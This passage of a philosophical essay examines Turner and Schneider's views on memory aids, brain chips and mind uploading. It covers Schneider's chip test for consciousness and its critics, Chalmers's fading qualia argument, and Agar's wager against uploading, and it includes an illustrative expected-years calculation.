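SenseCam only produces an archive, which somebody has to turn into a biography. Heersmink describes a project by Masashi Crete-Nishihata that made video biographies of twelve people with Alzheimer's or milder impairment. The patients and their families supplied the photographs, letters and music and directed the script, and they saw the result as a way to preserve the patient's personhood. In a related study, five patients compared their full set of SenseCam images with 24 images that their partner had chosen and narrated. Three preferred the full set. One said the edited version annoyed her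 a little because her partner had picked things that meant something to him but not to her.

The choice of images can also affect what people forget. In *Towards Augmented Human Memory*, Cinel, Cortis Mack and Ward (2018) took participants on a campus tour of objects in different locations, then had them use photographs to practice recalling half of the objects from half of the locations. Participants later remembered more of the practiced objects, but they were less likely to remember the other objects from those locations than objects from locations they had not practiced. Whoever selects the pictures for a lifelog may therefore strengthen some of the wearer's memories and weaken others.

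Heersmink regards the self as distributed across a person, their devices and other people, so he sees outside help with a narrative as normal. For him, the important thing is that people can edit their lifelogs to fit their own changing understanding of their lives. Editing also answers the philosopher Luciano Floridi's objection that the more memories people store externally, the less freedom they have to define themselves.

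Schechtman's account gives another reason to doubt that a device could take over. If a self-narrative is mostly an implicit way of experiencing one's life, a film on a server does nothing for Ana's identity until she comes to understand her life through it. A more realistic danger is that she gradually stops interpreting her life for herself. Leuenberger, in *AI 'can stunt the skills necessary for independent self-creation'*, argues that people who let AI tell them who they are and what they should do may lose the skill of deciding for themselves and slowly become the people the system predicted. This argument is philosophical, not an experimental finding. It also has less force for patients with dementia, who are losing the skill anyway and may need help to keep any self-narrative at all.

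### Brain chips

Turner and Schneider think chips could strengthen identity in the same way as external devices if they can preserve memories and personality traits. They add that it may even be possible to design a chip that preserves narrative structure. Clark and Chalmers would readily accept the step from notebook to chip. They imagine people plugging extra memory modules into their brains, and say the processes using those modules would be just as cognitive as if the modules had always been there.

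But putting a record inside the skull does not make it a memory. A chip that stored pictures from Ana's camera would be no more connected to her experiences than the camera is. A device that helps her own brain form memories, like the hippocampal stimulator tested in epilepsy patients, is a better candidate for strengthening psychological continuity.

Turner and Schneider also worry that people with such chips would live in the past. A chip that let Ana consciously recall many more memories in an hour might tempt her to pay less attention to the present. Turner and Schneider think this would make her less authentic, if existentialists such as Jean-Paul Sartre are right to connect authenticity with mindfulness. That connection is debatable. Leuenberger also draws on Sartre, but emphasizes choosing who to be and taking responsibility for it, which Ana might do better with more of her past available.

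The other worry is that chips would amplify the "cognitive noise" that Turner and Schneider blame for most psychological suffering. They argue that if Buddhists are right that all suffering comes from thinking, then making people faster or better thinkers will probably make them suffer more. This doesn't follow. All car crashes involve driving, but people who become better drivers don't crash more often. Turner and Schneider concede that some chips, such as Zen Garden, might avoid both problems.

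Both worries are very speculative. Nobody has built a chip of either kind, and Turner and Schneider cite no experiments to support them. The little related evidence available suggests the opposite. Silva and colleagues mention earlier research in which depressed people who practiced recalling specific memories later ruminated less. But that was ordinary training, and a chip that flooded someone with memories might have different effects. Neither worry is about survival, since Ana would have to still exist to dwell on her past or suffer from her thoughts.

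## Testing for consciousness, and the authors' advice on enhancement

The argument about memory chips assumed that people with chips stay conscious, but Turner and Schneider don't think anyone knows that yet. If Merge replaced the parts of Ana's brain that produce her experiences, and silicon could not produce them, the system in the cloud might talk and plan as she does without feeling anything. Turner and Schneider doubt that such a being, which philosophers call a zombie, would be a person at all, let alone Ana.

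Even if the upload were conscious, Merge could also fail because the upload might not be Ana. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of experience. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is still dead. For Ana to survive in any way she would care about, she must be the one who is conscious at the end of the five years.

Turner and Schneider advise customers to treat consciousness and personal identity as separate questions, partly because Schneider thinks experiments can test only for consciousness. A conscious copy would claim to be Ana whether or not it was, so asking it would be useless. Schneider expects a loss of consciousness to be detectable, because the patient would notice it or start to behave oddly.

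### The chip test

Schneider's doubts about silicon come partly from chemistry. Carbon forms stronger bonds than silicon and a much greater variety of compounds, which is why astrobiologists consider it better suited to life. Schneider and Mandik (2018), in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, suggest this difference might also matter to consciousness, even if silicon processes information faster. They offer this only as a reason to leave the question open. Schneider also points out that the brain does many complicated things unconsciously, such as turning the light that reaches the eye into a three-dimensional scene, so complex processing doesn't guarantee experience.

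Her chip test would work like this:

1. Surgeons replace a small part of the brain that contributes to conscious experience with a chip. In a milder version, they only suppress the tissue for a while and let the chip do its work.
2. The patient pays attention to their own experience and reports whether anything is missing. Researchers also look for unusual behavior.
3. If some aspect of experience has gone, the chip has failed as a substitute and the surgeons stop.
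4. If nothing has gone, they replace the next part, and continue until no biological brain remains.

One failure would show little, because the engineers might have built a bad chip. If chips kept failing for years, Schneider and Mandik would consider this some evidence, but not proof, that silicon cannot support consciousness. If surgeons replaced a whole brain with chips and the patient never noticed a loss, Schneider would see good reason to believe that silicon can support consciousness. A patient who lost part of their experience through an injury and regained it with a chip would provide similar evidence.

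Schneider and Mandik compare a failed chip to brain injuries such as blindness denial, but this example shows a weakness of the test. People with blindness denial insist that they can see, and others can tell from their behavior that they can't. A chip that processed visual information well would remove that clue.

### Would the patient notice?

Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020) develop this weakness into a general objection in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*. Schneider does not trust a person with a fully artificial brain who says "I'm still conscious", because a zombie would say the same. Udell and Schwitzgebel ask why she should trust the same patient's reports during the replacement, especially near the end, when almost all of the brain was already silicon.

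Turner and Schneider illustrate the problem with a deliberately simple model. Suppose the brain has an introspection module, which determines what a person is experiencing by sending queries to other regions. One of these, region B, normally produces the feeling of thirst. Surgeons suppress region B and connect a chip that receives the same inputs and sends the same outputs to the rest of the brain, including the replies to the introspection module. The module gets the usual answer, and the patient concludes after careful reflection that they still feel thirsty. They would conclude this whether or not the chip produced any feeling of thirst.

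An engineer who copies everything region B does will copy its replies too, even with no intent to deceive. Real introspection is surely more complicated, but Udell and Schwitzgebel think the same problem would arise in any realistic model. Replacing the brain slowly doesn't help either, since people can fail to notice a gradual error they would have noticed if it had happened all at once.

Some philosophers believe that genuine introspection cannot be mistaken, because a judgment such as "I am experiencing this" contains the experience itself. This view would not save the test, because a skeptic about silicon could accept it and still doubt that a patient with chips was introspecting at all, rather than producing the same words in some other way.

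Udell and Schwitzgebel conclude that the test has an "audience problem". People who already believe that silicon can be conscious don't need the test, and most people who doubt this shouldn't find the result convincing.

Schneider and Mandik had considered a chip doctored to signal consciousness when there was none. They argued that it might not be a true functional duplicate, because it would have to block the warning that consciousness was missing, which a conscious brain region never has to do. But this assumes that there would be a warning. In the thirst example there is none, because the chip sends the normal signals from the start.

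The example also makes failures harder to interpret. The rest of the brain produces the patient's report, so if the patient says that the thirst has gone, the chip must be sending a different signal from the one region B used to send. Engineers could adjust the signal until the patient stopped complaining, but nobody would know whether the thirst had returned.

Udell and Schwitzgebel still see a limited use for the test. Some theories, such as integrated information theory, tie consciousness to how a system's parts affect one another. An artificial brain built all at once might behave like the original person but be organized very differently inside, for example with signals flowing mostly in one direction. Replacing the brain part by part could reveal such differences. The test would then check whether the new brain has the right structure, and only people who already accept such a theory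 could infer that it was conscious.

### Chalmers's argument that consciousness would remain

Chalmers is more optimistic than Schneider. He considers a patient like Dave, whose behavior never changes because the silicon circuits do the same job as the neurons, and describes three things that could happen to the patient's consciousness:

- **It vanishes suddenly.** One replacement would then have to turn a fully conscious person into a zombie. If the engineers divided that step into ten smaller ones, consciousness would either fade over the ten or vanish at one of them, and they could divide that one again. In the end, either consciousness fades or a single neuron makes all the difference, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.
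- **It fades.** At some stage the patient might see only in black and white, yet still describe bright colors and believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious person who is functioning normally could be so wrong about their own experience.
- **It stays.** Chalmers considers this by far the most plausible outcome, and infers that a complete upload would be conscious too.

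The thirst example challenges the same kind of reasoning. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, had already used a similar model against Chalmers. In it, an introspection module at the front of the brain receives unchanged signals from altered visual areas at the back. If the signals are the same, it isn't absurd for the person to miss a real difference. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, called Chalmers's argument perhaps the strongest for the view that consciousness doesn't depend on a particular material, but thinks one can resist it by assuming that consciousness has vague boundaries and that conscious brain activity has a certain holistic structure.

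Chalmers also predicts that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, few will seriously doubt that they are conscious. He may be right about what people will believe, but a zombie that behaved normally would persuade them just as well.

Another objection is that the perfect substitutes may be impossible. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) draws on Rosa Cao, who emphasizes how much a neuron's activity depends on biological detail. Small differences in timing can have large effects, cell membranes contain tens of thousands of ion channels, and nitric oxide passes through the membrane and acts on structures inside. Schwitzgebel suspects that only another biological neuron could reproduce all of this. Schneider and Mandik likewise question whether a silicon system would be an exact functional duplicate. Chalmers's reasoning could then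 be sound for perfect substitutes but have little bearing on any chip that engineers can build.

It would also reveal little about Merge, because Merge is meant to improve Ana's functions, not just duplicate them. If she reported that her experience had changed, she might be describing either a loss or the intended improvement.

### Schneider and Schwitzgebel in 2025 and 2026

Schneider now puts more weight on physics. In her November 2025 post *Which AI's Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, she argues that whether a nonbiological system is conscious depends on the physical details of its hardware, including patterns of quantum coherence. On this view, two chips could carry out the same computation while only one supports experience. She recommends a toolkit of tests and mentions integrated information theory, a new measure called Spectral Phi and a test based on conversation, but not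 the chip test. Measuring the hardware would avoid relying on the patient's word. But the result would be only as reliable as the theory behind the measure, whereas much of the chip test's appeal was that people with different theories might accept it.

Schneider and her critic Schwitzgebel have also written a primer for policymakers with three colleagues. Schwitzgebel (2025) announced it in *Is AI Conscious?*, although he says his co-authors did almost all the work.

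Writing in 2026, Schwitzgebel holds that nobody knows whether AI systems will soon be conscious, and that nobody will know before companies have built thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is disputed. He thinks consciousness probably doesn't require human biology in every detail, because the universe is so large that other conscious beings probably exist, and it would be strange if they all had neurons just like ours. But he acknowledges that every conscious species might share some biological feature that silicon lacks. Ana therefore has no reliable test for either of her questions.

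### Humility and disclosure

Turner and Schneider's general advice is metaphysical humility, which means treating every claim about surviving radical enhancement as unsettled. They want public discussion of the problem, and they warn against assuming that researchers, journalists or business leaders who are excited about a technology are experts on whether its users survive.

Humility doesn't settle what Ana should buy, since someone who is unsure could either refuse Merge or gamble on it. Schneider and Mandik describe both attitudes. A cautious person would refuse enhancement until someone had confirmed that it preserves consciousness. Mandik calls the willingness to bet on survival "metaphysical daring", and argues that daring beings might outcompete cautious ones because they would make many digital backups of themselves. But his argument concerns which beings would become common, and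 zombies could spread in the same way.

Turner and Schneider's second proposal is that an agency such as the US Food and Drug Administration should require disclosure of the dispute about identity, just as drug companies must disclose medical risks. They model this on genetic counseling. At many American medical centers, patients considering a genetic test must first discuss its pros and cons with a counselor or nurse, then return to discuss the results.

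The first meeting would be useful to Ana, who may not know that philosophers disagree about whether she would survive. But her counselor could only describe the disagreement, whereas a genetic counselor can often tell a patient how likely a disease is. The second meeting would be odder, because whoever came back would say that the procedure had worked.

The main international standard on neurotechnology does not make such disclosure compulsory. It is a Recommendation adopted in November 2025 by the member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, as non-binding guidance that governments can use as a basis for their own policies (UN News, *Mind over machine*, 2025). Its aims include free and informed decisions about one's nervous system (UNESCO, 2025), and under it consent must be freely given and informed (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO adopts first global framework on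 neurotechnology ethics*). It also calls for clear consumer information about products that influence behavior or foster addiction (Smedley, 2025).

A first draft by UNESCO listed personal identity, privacy and freedom of thought as ethical issues, but "personal identity" could mean a person's sense of who they are rather than their survival. A government could decide that informed consent to something like Merge requires being told about the identity dispute. Such a rule would rarely apply for now, because the implants in use leave the brain in place.

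### Adding to the brain without replacing it

The chapter's most practical advice, at least for anyone who suspects that brain-based materialism may be true, is "Don't offload parts of the biological brain". Turner and Schneider consider that theory quite plausible because the brain does our thinking and perceiving. Even if AI could be conscious, they would want it to supplement living tissue rather than replace it, because a conscious replacement might still be someone else.

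People give up little by following the rule when an added chip works as well as a replacement, since Ana could get her better memory and keep her hippocampus. The rule also seems to allow some medical replacements, because Turner and Schneider speak of protecting intact tissue, and a patient whose hippocampus no longer works has less to protect. People would give up much more by following the rule when the whole brain is failing and uploading is the only alternative to death.

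A calculation of this writer's own, with invented figures, shows how much this matters. Suppose that uploading destroys Ana's brain but gives her 400 more years if it works, while staying biological gives her 40. Let *p* be the probability that the upload is both conscious and Ana. Uploading then gives her 400*p* expected years, which is more than 40 if *p* is above 10 percent. If she has only one year left without uploading, *p* needs to be above 0.25 percent.

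*p* depends on the answers to both of Ana's questions. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the upload would be conscious, and a 30 percent chance that a conscious upload would be her, *p* is 9 percent. Uploading then offers 36 expected years, which is slightly fewer than staying biological but far more than the one year a dying patient has left.

The calculation counts every year equally, although many people would not risk 40 fairly certain years for a small chance of 400. One way to represent this is to value a life by the square root of its length, so that 400 years are worth only about three times as much as 40. The thresholds then rise considerably:

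| Years left without uploading | Threshold if all years count equally | Threshold with square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 71% |
| 40 | 10% | 32% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 5% |

The calculation also ignores the quality of the extra years, the effects on Ana's family, and the option of waiting for a safer method. It assumes that survival is what matters, which Parfit denied. If the promised lifespan is long enough, it favors uploading even when the chance of survival is tiny, which is a reason to be suspicious of relying on expected years alone.

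Turner and Schneider could object more fundamentally that nobody has good grounds for any value of *p*. The share of philosophers who think uploading is survival is not the probability that they are right. But Ana still has to choose, and if uploading works, refusing could also deprive her of centuries of life.

### Agar's wager

Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that the risk of failure makes uploading irrational. He models his argument on Pascal's wager about belief in God and calls it Searle's Wager, after the philosopher John Searle, who denied that a computer could think merely by running a program. Someone who refuses to upload lives whether or not Searle is right, and can still use enhancements that leave the brain intact. Someone who uploads and destroys their brain gets a longer and more intelligent life if computers can think, but dies if they can't. Agar claims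 that even someone 80 percent confident that computers can think should refuse.

In terms of expected value, this follows only if the uploaded life would be less than 1.25 times as good as the biological one, since 80 percent of 1.25 is 1. With the figures of 400 and 40 years, Ana should accept. Agar would reject those figures because he expects that by the time anyone can upload, medicine may have ended aging and disease, and people might live for a thousand years in their own bodies. They would then have much more to lose by uploading and less to gain. He concedes that someone about to die of cancer is in a different position, and Schneider similarly admits that she might try brain chips if she had a month to live.

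Agar's argument therefore depends on a forecast that medicine will cure aging before uploading arrives, as well as on doubts about whether computers can be conscious. If uploading comes first, many of the people who consider it will be old or ill, and his argument will be much weaker for them. But he discusses only the risk that the upload would not be conscious. The risk that it would be someone else strengthens the case for refusing.

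The article *Searle's Wager* replies that a principle of avoiding anything that might cause death can't guide action, because too many actions might, such as crossing a road or having an operation. This works against the claim that any risk of death is reason enough to avoid something. But Agar also says that a tiny probability of death might not be enough, and his example is a 20 percent risk, which few people would accept for an operation they didn't need.

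Turner and Schneider, like Agar, favor enhancements that leave the biological brain in place, but they add that even these might end a person if they are radical enough. Suppose that Ana keeps every neuron but adds a system that gradually takes over her reasoning, her decisions and most of her memory. On a psychological theory, this could break her psychological continuity just as Merge could, even though her brain would be healthy. Turner and Schneider don't say how large an addition would have to be to have this effect.
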